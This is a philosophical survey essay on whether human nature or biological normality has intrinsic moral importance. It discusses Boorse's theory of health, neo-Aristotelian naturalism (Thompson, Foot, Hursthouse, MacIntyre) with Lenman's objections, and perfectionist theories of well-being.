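# Does Human Nature or Biological Normality Matter Morally in Itself?

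## What "human nature", "normal" and "intrinsic importance" mean

People often appeal to human nature, or to what is normal for human beings, when they argue about how to live and how to treat one another. Such appeals go back at least to Aristotle and are common today in disputes about medicine, disability and enhancement (using biomedical interventions to improve a capacity rather than to treat a disease). Some philosophers hold that the human way of life, or the normal working of a human body and mind, matters morally for its own sake. Others hold that what matters is how well people's lives go, or their rights, or their freedom to run their own affairs, and that calling a trait natural or normal adds no further reason for or against it.

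Suppose Ruth and Nora are the same age. Each is content with her work, friends and life, and neither would trade places with the other. Ruth's senses all work, but Nora has never had a sense of smell. She keeps a gas alarm in the kitchen, goes by the date on the milk, and likes food for its texture and heat. These arrangements work so well that the two women come out level when we count every pleasure, pain and achieved ambition. Anyone who thinks Nora's life is still worse in some way believes that functioning as humans typically do matters apart from its effects. But "typically", "normal" and "natural" each have several meanings, and much of the argument depends on which one a speaker intends.

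### Senses of "human nature"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Nature* entry traces much of the confusion about the term to a bundle of ideas that later philosophers took from the Greeks. Five senses of the term matter most for moral argument.

The thinnest sense of "human nature" is contrastive. It covers whatever in people does not result from human intention, meaning what remains without culture, upbringing and technology. Nora's inability to smell is natural in this sense, and a surgeon who restored her smell would be interfering with nature. So an argument for leaving nature alone and an argument for restoring normal function can support opposite conclusions, though both use the same vocabulary.

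In the statistical sense, human nature is the set of traits most people have, whether or not those traits are good. The philosopher Allen Buchanan, who defends enhancement, uses a version of this concept in which a trait belongs to human nature if most mature humans have it, if education and training cannot easily remove it, and if it helps to explain widespread behaviour and the differences between humans and other animals. The traits most people share can change. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Edouard Machery accepts that dark skin stopped being part of human nature about 7,000 years ago, if that is when skin colour began to vary.

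In a third, explanatory sense, human nature is whatever produces the typical human traits. Aristotle thought these traits came from something like a plan inside the organism, as an acorn contains the makings of an oak. Present-day accounts explain them by genes, developmental mechanisms and the environment children grow up in. Kronfeldner, Roughley and Toepfer (2014), in *Recent Work on Human Nature*, distinguish this explanatory use from describing what people are like. Language can belong to both the description and the explanation, since it is a typical human trait and also helps to explain others, from morality to the ability to speak Japanese.

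"Human nature" can also mean the mature form a human being tends towards. Aristotle treated this form both as the end of development and as the standard adults ought to reach, and the step from one to the other needs an argument. The mature form is not an average, as Groll and Lott show with the example of the mayfly in *Is there a role for 'human nature' in debates about human enhancement?* (2015). Only a few of the thousands that hatch reach adulthood, yet the adult is still what a mayfly grows into. They draw on the philosopher Michael Thompson, who uses "life form" for the characteristic way a kind of organism lives and develops. A statement that describes a life form, such as "the tiger has four legs", is a natural-historical judgment. It doesn't mean that all tigers, or even most, have four legs, so it would stay true if a disease left every living tiger with three, and each of those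 tigers would be missing a leg.

Finally, "human nature" can mean what makes something human. Many philosophers once looked for an essence, a set of inner features that all humans and only humans have. Evolutionary biologists instead go by descent, and this change also raises problems for some of the other senses. Ramsey points out in *Human Nature* that a rhinoceros calf without a horn is still a rhinoceros, because its species depends on its place on the tree of life rather than its traits.

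Hostility to strangers, one of Buchanan's examples, shows how much the senses of "human nature" differ. In the contrastive sense, it is natural only to the extent that nobody taught it, so any part that comes from propaganda doesn't count. In the statistical sense, it belongs to human nature if most adults have it and training does little to change it. In the explanatory sense, human nature is whatever mechanism produces the hostility, not the hostility itself. The hostility is irrelevant to what makes someone human, since a person who welcomes every stranger is as human as anyone else.

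Whether the mature human form includes hostility of this kind is disputed. Groll and Lott argue that it doesn't, because calling an attitude a bias already implies that the person weighs other people wrongly. On their view, the hostility is a malfunction, like a heart defect that most people happen to have. But much depends on how the disposition is described. If we call it "caution around people one does not know", the description no longer implies a malfunction, and we need some other way to tell whether the human form includes it.

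### Normal functioning

The most influential definition of "normal" in medicine comes from the philosopher Christopher Boorse. In *Health as a Theoretical Concept* (1977), he tries to define health without any value judgment, building the definition in four steps.

- A reference class is a group of organisms with the same functional design: members of one species, of the same sex and age group.
- A part or process has as its normal function the contribution it typically makes, within that class, to the individual's survival and reproduction. The heart's function is to pump blood and not to make a thumping sound, because pumping is what keeps its owner alive.
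- Health is the readiness of every part to perform all its normal functions, on the occasions that typically call for them, with at least typical efficiency.
- A disease is an internal state that reduces some functional ability below typical efficiency.

Boorse later replaced "disease" in this scheme with the broader term "pathological condition". The species norm is the standard used to judge individuals, and species-typical functioning is functioning that meets it.

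Boorse's definition uses statistics twice. Detecting odours counts as a function of the nose only because noses typically help people survive that way, and a part counts as normal if its efficiency falls "within or above some chosen central region" of the distribution. Suppose a test measures how well a nose detects smells such as smoke and rotten meat, and the scores of women in their thirties form a bell curve with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. A woman who scores 85 is unusual but healthy. If the normal region starts two standard deviations below the average, at 40, a woman who scores 43 is normal, as are all but about 230 women in every 10,000. If it starts one and a half standard deviations below, at 45, about 670 women in 10,000 fall short, including her, although her nose is the same.

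The reference class matters just as much. If women in their seventies average 45 on the same test, a score of 43 is ordinary for them on either cut-off. If dirty air lowered the average for women in their thirties to 43, nearly all of them would count as healthy. To avoid that result, Boorse proposes a further clause that counts any limit on function caused by the environment as a disease, however common it is.

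Boorse admits that the cut-off is a matter of convention, but thinks it seldom matters because most diseases involve deficits that are rare by any reasonable standard. Sometimes, though, it matters a great deal. Kahane and Savulescu (2012), in *The Concept of Harm and the Significance of Normality*, give the example of intellectual disability, which is commonly defined as an IQ below 70, two standard deviations below the mean. A cut-off of one standard deviation would put the line at 85. Where the law exempts people with an intellectual disability from execution, a murderer with an IQ of 72 might be executed while one with an IQ of 69 is spared.

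Nora's nose fails the test on any cut-off, so on Boorse's account she has a pathological condition, whether or not she has alarms. It doesn't follow that her life is worse. Boorse says that the ideal behind these judgments is statistical, not moral, and that disease and misfortune often don't coincide. Cowpox benefited people at risk of smallpox, and being short can disadvantage a person more than a mild allergy does, though shortness within the ordinary range is not a disease. An argument from "abnormal" to "worse off" therefore needs a further premise. Kingma (2007), in *What is it to be healthy?*, denies that Boorse can keep values out of even his definition. If that is right, a moral argument that starts from normal function may already assume part of its conclusion.

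### Intrinsic importance

A thing has instrumental value if it is good because of what it leads to, and intrinsic value if it is good for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) entry introduces the distinction with questions like why regular exercise is good. The likely answer is that it promotes health. If someone then asks what is good about health, one can name something further, such as the plans and pleasures it makes possible, or reply that being healthy just is a good way to be. The second reply treats health as good for its own sake, so the questions can stop there.

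Health may be good for a villain without it being morally good that the villain is healthy, and the question about Nora is primarily about what is good for her. The word "intrinsic" also has two meanings here. G. E. Moore held that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its internal properties, and *A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen 1999) distinguishes this from the value a thing has for its own sake. On Boorse's definition, normality could never have value of Moore's kind, because whether a score of 43 is normal depends on how other women score, so a nose can become normal while nothing inside it changes. People who think normality is important in itself must therefore mean that it is valuable for its own sake.

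Someone who appeals to nature or normality, for example by saying that it is not natural for people to live to 150, could be making any of four different claims.

1. *Normality is good in itself for the person.* A life of 150 years would lack something for the one who lives it, however pleasant it was. Likewise Nora is missing something even though nothing else goes worse.
2. *Nature is an authority on how to act.* That a trait belongs to human nature gives people a reason to respect or keep it. Most defenders have in mind a pro tanto reason, one that counts for or against an act but that other reasons can outweigh.
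3. *Nature is evidence of what is good or safe.* Bodies that evolved to last about eighty years will probably go wrong in unforeseen ways if doctors stretch them to 150.
4. *Normality matters only through its effects.* Pensions, careers and families assume lives of the usual length, so very long ones would cause trouble until those arrangements changed.

Only the first two are claims of intrinsic importance. The test is whether any reason remains when all the effects are known and equal, as in the case of Ruth and Nora. On the evidential claim none does, because the evidence is only a substitute for knowing the effects. Boorse gives some ground for taking that evidence seriously, since natural selection has fitted typical human functioning to a way of life that people by and large value.

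The claim about effects can still support much of what people want from the idea of normality. Kahane and Savulescu think neither biological nor statistical normality matters in itself, but that statistical normality often matters because of its effects. Blind people lack opportunities that most people around them have. When money is short, that can be a reason of justice to cure blindness before raising average intelligence, even if each would add the same amount of well-being.

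### Five views

"Natural" has a different sense in ethical naturalism, the view that moral facts are, or are settled by, natural facts, which are usually understood as facts that scientific methods can discover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) entry contrasts it with the views that moral facts are supernatural and that they are a third kind of fact. Ethical naturalism does not imply that what is natural is good. A philosopher who identifies goodness with pleasure is an ethical naturalist but may not care about normal function. Conversely, a believer who thinks God designed human nature may treat it as an authority and reject ethical naturalism.

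Some ethical naturalists, including Philippa Foot and Rosalind Hursthouse, base morality on human nature. They judge people good or defective by the standard of the human form of life, much as one might judge a tiger by the standard of the tiger's. Foot calls doing well or badly as a member of one's life form "natural goodness" or "natural defect". The obvious worry is that being good *as* a specimen of one's kind need not be good *for* the individual. A mayfly may be an excellent specimen and benefit little from it.

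Perfectionism is the view that the good life consists in developing and exercising the capacities central to human nature. Writers such as Leon Kass, Francis Fukuyama and Michael Sandel urge caution about enhancement because they think something in human nature as it now stands is worth preserving. In political philosophy, Norman Daniels uses Boorse's account of normal functioning to determine what medical care people are owed.

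The opposing view to all four is that naturalness and normality have no moral weight of their own. Groll and Lott, who reject this view, call its central thesis the Inert View. It holds that the mere fact that a trait is part of human nature implies nothing about what anyone should do. Defenders such as Buchanan can agree that a working nose is usually worth having, but they would give the same reasons for wanting a nose better than any human has ever had.

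## The view that a human being's goodness is set by the human form of life

Neo-Aristotelian naturalists, who hold the first of these four views, think that justice and courage are good in a human being in the way that deep roots are good in an oak. Moosavi explains in *Neo-Aristotelian naturalism as ethical naturalism* that roots let an oak live as oaks do, and the virtues let a human being live as human beings do. In both cases the standard comes from the kind of living thing it is, not from what anyone wants of it. On this view, human nature therefore has some authority over how people should act, and the view's defenders disagree mainly about what that authority covers.

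### Aristotle's function argument

The view goes back to a short argument in Book I, chapter 7 of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. Aristotle thinks everyone agrees that the highest good is *eudaimonia*, which is usually translated as "happiness", though he means a life that goes well as a whole, not a feeling. People disagree about what such a life consists of. To find out, he asks what the function of a human being is, meaning the activity characteristic of human beings.

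1. If a thing has a function, its good lies in performing that function well. The good of a flute player, as a flute player, lies in playing well.
2. Human beings have a function. Carpenters and shoemakers have one, and so do eyes, hands and feet, so it would be strange if a human being as such had none.
3. The human function must be peculiar to humans. That rules out feeding and growing, which plants also do, and perceiving, which horses and oxen also do. Activity that involves reason is what remains.
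4. A good member of a kind has the same function as any other member but performs it well. A lyre player plays the lyre, and a good one plays it well.
5. To perform an activity well is to perform it with the virtue, or excellence, that belongs to it.

Aristotle concludes that the human good is rational activity in accordance with virtue. He adds that this activity must last a complete life, because a short period of it does not make a person happy.

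The second premise, that human beings have a function, looks weak. A carpenter has a function because people want things built, and an eye has one because of what it does for the body, but human beings as such are not employed to do anything and are not organs of anything larger. The third premise doesn't lead directly to virtue either, since forging banknotes takes reason and no other animal does it. Aristotle would reply that the forger reasons badly about how to live, but then the argument depends mostly on what "well" means. The first premise moves from what makes someone a good flute player to what is good for that person, but practising ten hours a day might make someone a fine player and give them a wretched life.

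The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the idea of humans as rational animals is a foundation of Aristotle's ethics, but leaves open whether he meant it as a biological claim. His modern followers rely less on finding an activity peculiar to humans. They try to show that any living thing is subject to a standard just by being alive, which would repair the second premise.

### Why describing life already involves a standard

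Thompson (1995) begins *The Representation of Life* by asking what it takes to see something as alive. Biology textbooks often open with a list of the signs of life, and the list Thompson examines includes reproduction, in which living things make copies of themselves. That definition doesn't specify how a copy must resemble the original. A butterfly reproduces even though the caterpillar that hatches from its egg looks nothing like it, and many chemicals that aren't alive produce more of the same chemical in the right solution. Thompson thinks nothing in the individual organism settles which likenesses count.

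To see something as alive, he argues, is to see it as eating, growing or reproducing, or as having parts such as wings and roots. What counts as any of these depends on the kind of organism. Cell division looks much the same under a microscope in an amoeba and in a human being. In the amoeba it is reproduction, because one organism becomes two, but in the human being it is part of growth or self-maintenance, and reproduction is a different process. No one could tell the difference by looking more closely at the dividing cells, just as no one could tell from a recording of someone saying "gift" whether the word means a present, as in English, or poison, as in German.

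One might answer that the DNA differs. So Thompson imagines a lake in South America where cells exactly like human cells arise by accident and multiply, forming a one-celled species. Cells from the lake and human cells from a laboratory flask would pass all the same tests. Yet cell division is the reproduction of a species only in the lake, not in the flask.

If this is right, even the remark that a cat is drinking its milk relies on some idea of how cats live. Thompson calls this background the life form. Suppose lightning strikes a swamp and happens to assemble a particle-for-particle duplicate of Thompson. According to him, the duplicate has no life form, so it has no arms or brain and isn't alive. Many readers will find this hard to believe, since the duplicate would turn its head when they shouted. If it does breathe, then not every description of life depends on a life form. Lewens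 (2020), in *Species natures*, grants that we presuppose life forms when we describe organisms but denies that this shows they exist.

Natural-historical judgments such as "the tiger has four legs" can't be statistical generalizations, since "the mayfly breeds shortly before dying" is true even though most mayflies die before breeding. *Apprehending Human Form* (Thompson 2004) gives the example of a jellyfish that lays hundreds of eggs. If most of the eggs developed the way a naturalist describes, the seas would fill with jellyfish within a few generations.

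Natural-historical judgments also differ in logic from claims about what most cats are like. If cats have four legs and cats have two eyes, then cats have four legs and two eyes. The same inference fails with "most". In a club where 60% of the members own a bicycle and 60% own a piano, as few as 20% may own both. If we keep joining true natural-historical judgments about cats, we end up with a description that no actual cat has ever fitted, because every cat has some defect.

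From these judgments Thompson draws a simple pattern of inference, which we can apply to the tiger:

- The tiger has four legs.
- This tiger has three.
- So this tiger is defective in having only three.

A different inference concludes that a tiger is odd because it has three legs and most tigers have four. What most tigers are like has little to do with this tiger. The first inference relies instead on the tiger's life form, which bears directly on this tiger because we already needed it to recognise the animal's limbs as legs, so we are judging the animal by the same standard we used to describe it.

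Thompson denies that "the tiger has four legs" contains a hidden "should". He thinks the description comes first and the judgment of defect follows from it. Moosavi, in *Natural Goodness without Natural History*, gives some reason to doubt that order. Natural-historical judgments are connected as means and ends. For example, the bobcat hunts at dawn and dusk in order to stalk its prey unseen. Causes alone don't create this kind of connection. Geologists speak of the life cycle of a volcano, in which each stage causes the next, but a volcano that never erupts isn't defective. Moosavi concludes that "in order to" must imply a contribution to something good in the bobcat's life. If so, the description of a life form already contains an evaluation, and defenders of the theory can't claim to derive values from neutral facts, though Moosavi thinks they never needed to.

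Moosavi's main objection is that Thompson's rule misjudges individuals that cope in unusual ways. Suppose a goat without forelegs learns to hop upright, and its spine and muscles change shape to suit. Goats don't have spines of that shape, so the rule counts the new shape as a further defect, even though it lets this goat get about. Moosavi would rather base the standard on how the individual itself would fare under different conditions. That keeps natural goodness but gives up the species norm, the part of the theory that bears most directly on whether normality matters.

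### Philippa Foot on the will

Philippa Foot, an Oxford philosopher who had taught Thompson in California, applied this pattern to morality in her book *Natural Goodness* (2001). In an interview published as *The Grammar of Goodness* (Voorhoeve 2009), she said that news of the concentration camps had turned her to moral philosophy in 1945. The leading theories of the time treated moral judgments as expressions of attitude. She thought that if such a theory were true, there would be no substance in saying to a Nazi "we are right, and you are wrong".

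Foot first limits Thompson's inference to features that play a part in the life of the species. A male peacock needs its brightly coloured tail to attract a mate, so one with a dull tail is defective. But as far as Foot knows, the blue patch on a blue tit's head does nothing, and a blue tit without it is merely unusual. Levy (2009), in *Philippa Foot's Theory of Natural Goodness*, reconstructs the method in stages. We start with what the life of a species involves, which for plants and animals is roughly self-maintenance and reproduction. Then we describe how the species manages these things, for example that deer run fast. This gives us the norm that deer ought to be fast, and we judge individual deer by it.

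The norm depends on the general role of speed in the life of deer, so a slow deer is defective even on a day when a fast one runs into a trap. The trait also doesn't have to benefit the individual that has it. A honeybee that doesn't dance to show the others where food is is defective, and so is a wolf that eats with the pack without joining the hunt, though neither necessarily suffers for it. This is important to Foot's account of justice, because a just person often loses something by acting justly.

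On this account Nora, who has never been able to smell, has a natural defect. Whether her gas alarm could remove it is much the same question that Voorhoeve asked Foot about false teeth. Foot replied that the conditions that set the standard can't be too narrow, and that only a small part of humanity has false teeth. Similarly, fierceness isn't a defect in a lion, even if it causes trouble in a zoo. But she allowed that standards can change when a way of life does, as speed may matter less to foxes now that many of them live in towns. If nearly everyone lived as Nora does, being unable to smell might no longer be a defect.

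None of this makes Nora a worse person, because Foot takes moral judgment to be about the will. Human beings have abilities that other animals lack, so they can also fail in ways that other animals can't. Foot says that an animal that liked alcohol and had an endless supply would probably drink itself to death, whereas a person can foresee the result and hold back. So people need temperance as deer need speed, and she thinks the judgment has the same logic in both cases. For Foot, a virtue is a disposition to treat certain things as reasons for acting, and a vice is a defect in that disposition.

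Her account of promising, which draws on the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, is an example. People often need to rely on others whom they can neither force nor watch. Parents, for instance, may want to be sure that if they die, someone will look after their children. A promise can provide this assurance by binding another person's will, but only among people who treat having promised as a reason to act. Humans depend on such arrangements in the way that wolves depend on hunting together, so on her account someone who sees no reason to keep a promise has a defective will.

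In *Natural Goodness*, Foot retells a story about the explorer Maklay, whose servant had agreed to work for him on condition that Maklay never photograph him. One day, while the servant was fast asleep, Maklay could have taken a scientifically valuable picture without him ever knowing, but he kept his promise. Foot thinks taking the photograph would have been wrong even if it left nobody worse off, because a promise that lapses whenever breaking it does no harm can't give people the assurance they need.

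Maklay's reason was that he had promised, not that promise-keeping is natural. On Foot's view, human nature explains why a person who ignores such reasons is reasoning badly. She claims that facts about what human beings need determine which dispositions of the will are good. This doesn't commit her to the cruder claim that a trait deserves respect because it is part of human nature. She would argue for rights in the same way, because society depends on a strict rule against killing people and taking their tools, but not on a strict rule against annoying them.

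Levy objects that goodness of this sort is too common to be important. A chisel with soft steel is a bad chisel, and a plague virus is defective if it fails to make people vomit and so spread it, but neither fact gives anyone a reason to help. Foot must therefore restrict the relevant functions first to human ones, then to those of the human will. The restriction is reasonable, but at each stage our reasons to act seem to come from the narrower subject rather than from the idea of function that bees and people share.

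A further problem comes from the saying, which Foot borrows from the philosopher Peter Geach, that humans need virtues as bees need stings. Levy points out that worker bees sting, while drones have no stinger and are none the worse for it. A hive needs only some of its members to be able to sting. By the same reasoning, human life might need only most people to keep their promises, and a charming cheat could be no more defective than a drone. To rule this out, Foot would have to show that honesty is like eyesight, which everyone should have, and not like a job that some members do for the rest. She has part of an answer, since she thinks that all human beings face danger, temptation and loss, and so need courage and temperance. This answer is harder to extend to justice, because the cheat needs other people's justice more than his own.

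There is also the gap between what makes someone a good human being and what is good for that person. Foot tries to close it by asking what it means to benefit someone. Frederick and Rosemary West, a British couple, abused and murdered young people for pleasure. Would someone who enabled them to continue have benefited them? "Surely not!", Foot told Voorhoeve, and she concluded that one way of thinking about a person's good excludes the pursuit of evil. The example is powerful but not decisive, because one could also say that the helper did benefit the Wests and that this was a terrible thing to do.

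### Hursthouse's four ends and MacIntyre on dependence

In *On Virtue Ethics* (1999), Rosalind Hursthouse gives the scheme more structure. She judges living things by how well they serve four ends: the survival of the individual, the continuance of the species, characteristic pleasure and freedom from pain, and the good functioning of the social group. Plants have only the first two. The third applies to animals that can feel, and the fourth to those that live in groups. An organism must also serve these ends in the way characteristic of its species, which has some odd results, as Lenman (2005) notes in *The Saucer of Mud, the Kudzu Vine and the Uxorious Cheetah*. A good cuckoo exploits the parental care of other birds. A male polar bear that protects its young is defective, but a male cheetah that leaves his heavily pregnant mate to hunt by herself is not.

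With human beings, Hursthouse applies the four ends to traits of character. Courage helps people defend themselves and their children, and honesty and generosity help groups function and make life in them more pleasant. But people, unlike cheetahs, can look at how human beings have usually lived, decide that there is no good reason for it, and do something else. So Hursthouse takes the characteristic human way of pursuing the four ends to be the rational way, by which she means any way that we can rightly see as good. A devoted father in a society of absent fathers may have excellent reasons for what he does, so his case differs from the polar bear's.

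That saves her from some ugly conclusions, but it also limits what human nature can contribute, because we already have to make ethical judgments to know which ways of living we can *rightly* see as good. Hursthouse accepts this. She expects people to start from their existing ethical views and examine them bit by bit, using the four ends as a constraint rather than as a proof that would convert a villain. If a trait that people admire turned out to shorten lives, harm children, spoil people's enjoyment and set them against each other, it would be hard to keep calling it a virtue.

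Alasdair MacIntyre's *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999) starts with infancy, illness, injury and old age, which he thinks philosophers in this tradition have wrongly neglected. Aristotle's model is a self-sufficient adult man, and his "great-souled" man is ashamed to receive benefits. MacIntyre points out that nobody learns to reason about how to live without years of care from other people, who often get little in return, and that most people will need such care again. He also uses studies of dolphins to argue that animals can have reasons for what they do without language, and that human reasoning therefore grows out of animal life and remains part of it.

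He concludes that people need two sets of virtues. One set enables them to think for themselves, which includes standing back from their present desires. He calls the other set the virtues of acknowledged dependence. The most important of these is "just generosity", which means giving according to need, regardless of what the recipient has given or will give back. A community without it could not bring up independent reasoners, so even people who prize independence have reason to value it.

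MacIntyre thinks human nature does more than constrain ethical views. On his account, facts about human vulnerability show what people need in order to flourish, and people can learn a good deal from those needs about how to treat one another. He also changes how we see the human form by placing everyone on a single scale of disability, along which each person moves up and down over a lifetime. Needing help is then a normal part of being human, although blindness or paralysis can still be a defect in Thompson's sense. But MacIntyre's argument doesn't obviously provide a reason to give anything back to someone who has had all the care he needed, expects to die quickly, and would rather not reciprocate.

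### Authority over someone who can reason

Lenman thinks this is a fundamental difficulty for the whole approach. He imagines a cuckoo that decides it is unfair to leave its chicks to other birds and raises them itself, and a male cheetah that hunts for his pregnant mate so that she can rest. A biologist might call these animals defective in a technical sense, because they don't behave as their species does, but nobody would think anything was really wrong with them. Lenman suspects that the original judgments about cuckoos and cheetahs were classifications, not evaluations.

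An obvious objection is that Lenman should not have made his animals rational. Hursthouse follows John McDowell in holding that a creature that can reason, like the rational wolf in one of McDowell's examples, can step back and ask why it should live as its kind does. Lenman answers that this only makes the puzzle worse. If a species' nature has no authority over creatures that can reason, the authority of virtue must come from somewhere else, and it is hard to see what the comparisons with oaks and owls were meant to explain. He says that a greenhouse contains healthy and sickly plants, but no reasons to do anything unless a person is inside.

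Lenman makes the same point with the kudzu vine, an aggressive weed that no sensible person wants to see thrive. Foot would say that a healthy kudzu is a good kudzu, whatever gardeners think. Lenman would be happy just to call it healthy, since botany would lose nothing by giving up the word "good". Ethics can't give up such words, because without "good" and "should" nobody could ask what to do. He adds that Darwin showed that talk of what an organ is for is shorthand for a long and purposeless process of selection. Woodford (2016) disputes this, arguing that evolutionary biology can't settle what ultimately explains purpose in nature. But Lenman is asking for a reason to promote a kudzu vine's purposes, and showing that those purposes are real wouldn't by itself supply one.

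Foot's answer starts from practical reason, the capacity to recognise and act on reasons. She had once believed that a person's reasons depend on their desires. Like many others, she then had to explain how it could be rational to make a great sacrifice for someone else, and she told Voorhoeve that nobody had managed it. Her friend Warren Quinn suggested a way out by asking why anyone should care so much about acting rationally if despicable acts could count as rational. Foot concluded that "rationality must pass the test of morality", rather than the other way round.

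She defends this with the case of a young smoker who cares about being well dressed at forty but doesn't care whether he gets lung cancer in twenty years. Voorhoeve admitted he was tempted to say that the smoker was missing something he should recognise. If so, a person can have a reason that doesn't depend on what he cares about. Foot says that once we allow this for prudence, it is very hard to find a principle that rules it out for justice and charity. On her account, human beings need to look after their future, deal justly with each other and take effective means to their ends, and someone who fails in any of these has a defect of practical reason.

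An obvious candidate for such a principle is that the smoker will get the cancer himself, whereas the victim of an injustice is somebody else. Foot can reply that this difference shouldn't matter if the smoker cares no more about his future self than about strangers. Her argument has less force against anyone willing to say that the smoker isn't irrational, only unlucky in his desires, which is an uncomfortable view but a consistent one.

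Lenman accepts much of Foot's answer. He agrees that there is no neutral idea of rationality, prior to our moral standards, which morality has to satisfy, but he questions what natural goodness adds. He describes a gangster, Al, who doesn't care about anyone else. Foot can say that Al has reasons to stop and fails to see them. Lenman can say much the same while holding that the judgment expresses our own moral commitments, and he doesn't see how mentioning the human life form gives it any more force for Al. This seems right as far as Foot's argument goes. Her argument rests almost entirely on Quinn's question and the example of the smoker, and both would be just as persuasive to someone who had never considered what makes an oak's roots good.

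Thompson's defence in *Apprehending Human Form* gives the human life form a more specific role, which is to explain how calling an act unjust differs from calling it bad manners. Bad manners offend against convention. On Thompson's account, to call an act unjust is to say that the agent's will or practical reason isn't working as it should in a human being, as we might say of someone's sight. The reasons a person has are the ones that person would take into account when reasoning well. Thompson doesn't think we discover what good reasoning is by observing people, as a Martian with a telescope would have to. He suggests that we might know from inside that justice matters, in a similar way to how a man who gets up to take a camera upstairs knows what he is doing without watching himself do it.

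So biology supplies none of the premises. Thompson claims that human nature determines what kind of judgment a moral judgment is and how widely it applies. Callicles, a character in Plato who thinks ordinary justice is a trick to restrain the strong, could accept this framework and disagree only about what a sound human being is like. Thompson even allows that Callicles might be right about Martians, if justice had no place in their form of life. Eckert (2025) also grants that appeals to human nature are underdetermined, which leaves much room for disagreement about what they require.

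In an appendix to *The Representation of Life* he says that our confidence in justice must "at a certain level, be groundless", because thinking in terms of justice is part of what makes us the kind of creature we are. He therefore declines to meet Lenman's demand from outside ethics. His reply does not change Al's or Callicles's position, and it means that someone who already believes that justice gives everyone reasons could drop the appeal to the life form without losing much. They would need another explanation of how justice differs from etiquette, and would have to decide what to say about the Martians.

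## The view that a good life develops human nature

While Foot and her followers ask what makes someone a good human being, perfectionists ask what makes a human life good. Their answer is developing the capacities central to human nature, which usually include reasoning, carrying out plans, making friends and using the body. If they are right, human nature matters directly, because a good life consists in living up to it.

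The view is appealing partly because it explains why different things are good for different creatures. Dorsey, in *Prudential Perfectionism* (2024), observes that hunting birds is good for his cat, while successful projects and close relationships are among the things that are good for him. The obvious explanation is that he and the cat are different kinds of creature with different capacities. Prinzing, in *Explanatory perfectionism* (2020), adds that people already think this way about other living things, such as redwoods and wolves, and that it would be very strange if a living thing's kind mattered to what is good for it in every case except the human one.

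Perfectionism may also help explain why particular things are good for people. Many philosophers think that knowledge, friendship and achievement are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Critics ask why these things count and others don't. Perfectionists can reply that each one develops a human capacity. Knowledge develops the ability to understand the world, friendship the ability to live with others, and achievement the ability to carry out plans. This doesn't commit perfectionists to a single best way of life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) points out that people with different talents may do best by developing different sides of their nature, one as an artist and another as an athlete.

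### From human nature to a list of goods

The most detailed modern version of this view is in Thomas Hurka's *Perfectionism* (1993). Hurka first has to say which properties belong to human nature. In *Perfectionism and Dignity*, Gilabert argues against defining them as the properties only humans have. If we found beings on a distant planet who reasoned as well as we do, reasoning would no longer be unique to humans, but it would be just as good for us.

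Hurka turns instead to essential properties, which nothing could lack and still be human. That criterion alone includes trivial properties, since every human being is necessarily identical with itself and able to block the sun from someone else's view. So Hurka adds that the properties must be conditioned on being a living thing, which means roughly that only living things can have them. This excludes both examples, because a boulder is also identical with itself and casts a shadow. The remaining properties are having a body that works in certain ways, theoretical rationality (the capacity to form beliefs on the basis of evidence) and practical rationality (the capacity to form intentions and act on them).

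As von Kriegstein reconstructs the argument in *Perfection and Success* (2024), Hurka holds that exercising theoretical rationality to a high degree means having many true and justified beliefs that connect with one another in complex ways. This amounts to knowing a lot, so knowledge is on the list of goods because of what human beings are.

Hurka avoids the phrase "good for". He thinks developed human nature is simply good, wherever it occurs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this makes it somewhat mysterious why people's own development should have special value for them. Hurka's theory directs everyone to promote the greatest development of all human beings.

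Richard Kraut disagrees with Hurka about this, arguing in *What Is Good and Why* (2007) that goods are good for someone, so we can't tell what is good for a living thing until we know what sort of thing it is. Shea and Kintz (2022), in *A Thomistic Solution to the Deep Problem for Perfectionism*, give the example of coffee, which may be good for a tired spouse but is poisonous to the dog. For Kraut, to flourish is to develop and exercise one's powers, including emotional, social and sensory powers as well as intellectual ones. He develops this view by adjusting his account of human powers and his judgments about which lives go well to fit each other, rather than by deriving it from a neutral description of the human essence.

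### Lighting fires and throwing cards

Bernard Williams's *Morality* (1972) raised the best-known objection to this view, which philosophers call the wrong-properties objection. Many characteristic human activities have no obvious value, such as lighting fires, eating both plants and meat, and having sex in every season. If developing what is characteristically human makes a life good, someone who seldom lights a fire would be worse off for that reason alone.

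Hurka's definition deals with these examples because neither trait is essential to being human. People who had never discovered fire would still be human, and so would people who had sex only in spring. But the definition still has some odd results. Von Kriegstein mentions an example from the philosopher Philip Kitcher of someone who produces elaborate sweat stains. Sweating uses the body as running does, and inanimate objects can't do it. A perfectionist who thinks that athletes develop their physical nature has to explain why someone skilled at producing sweat stains does not.

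Defining human nature more narrowly to exclude useless capacities can also exclude obvious goods. Dorsey takes an example from P. G. Wodehouse, in which Bertie Wooster, hiding from his aunt's angry telegrams, spends a restful afternoon at his club throwing cards into a top hat. The afternoon, or at least its pleasure, is good for him, but it is hard to say which human excellence he is developing. If perfectionists broaden their definition to include what Bertie is doing, they may also have to readmit useless capacities, such as those for making fires and sweat stains.

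The philosopher Gwen Bradford, in *Problems for Perfectionism* (2016), replies that seeking pleasure and avoiding pain is fundamental to human nature, so Bertie is succeeding at something characteristically human. Dorsey answers that humans also characteristically have sex regardless of the season, so by the same reasoning someone who wants sex only in winter must be failing at something. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a person can succeed or fail in seeking pleasure, whereas being indifferent to the season has no aim. But this defense of Bradford adds a requirement that the relevant capacities have aims, and that requirement needs some justification besides giving the right answer about Bertie.

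Haybron (2007) presents a harder case in *Well-Being and Virtue*. Angela, a distinguished British diplomat of 62, is about to retire to a villa in Tuscany with her husband. They have friends nearby, and her daughter and grandchildren live in Milan. Then a crisis breaks out, and her government asks her to take a post in which she might help prevent a war. No one would blame her for refusing, but she accepts. The work is absorbing and not unpleasant on the whole, though much less pleasant than retirement would have been. She retires six years later and, after five agreeable years, dies of a stroke that would have killed her at the same time if she had refused the post.

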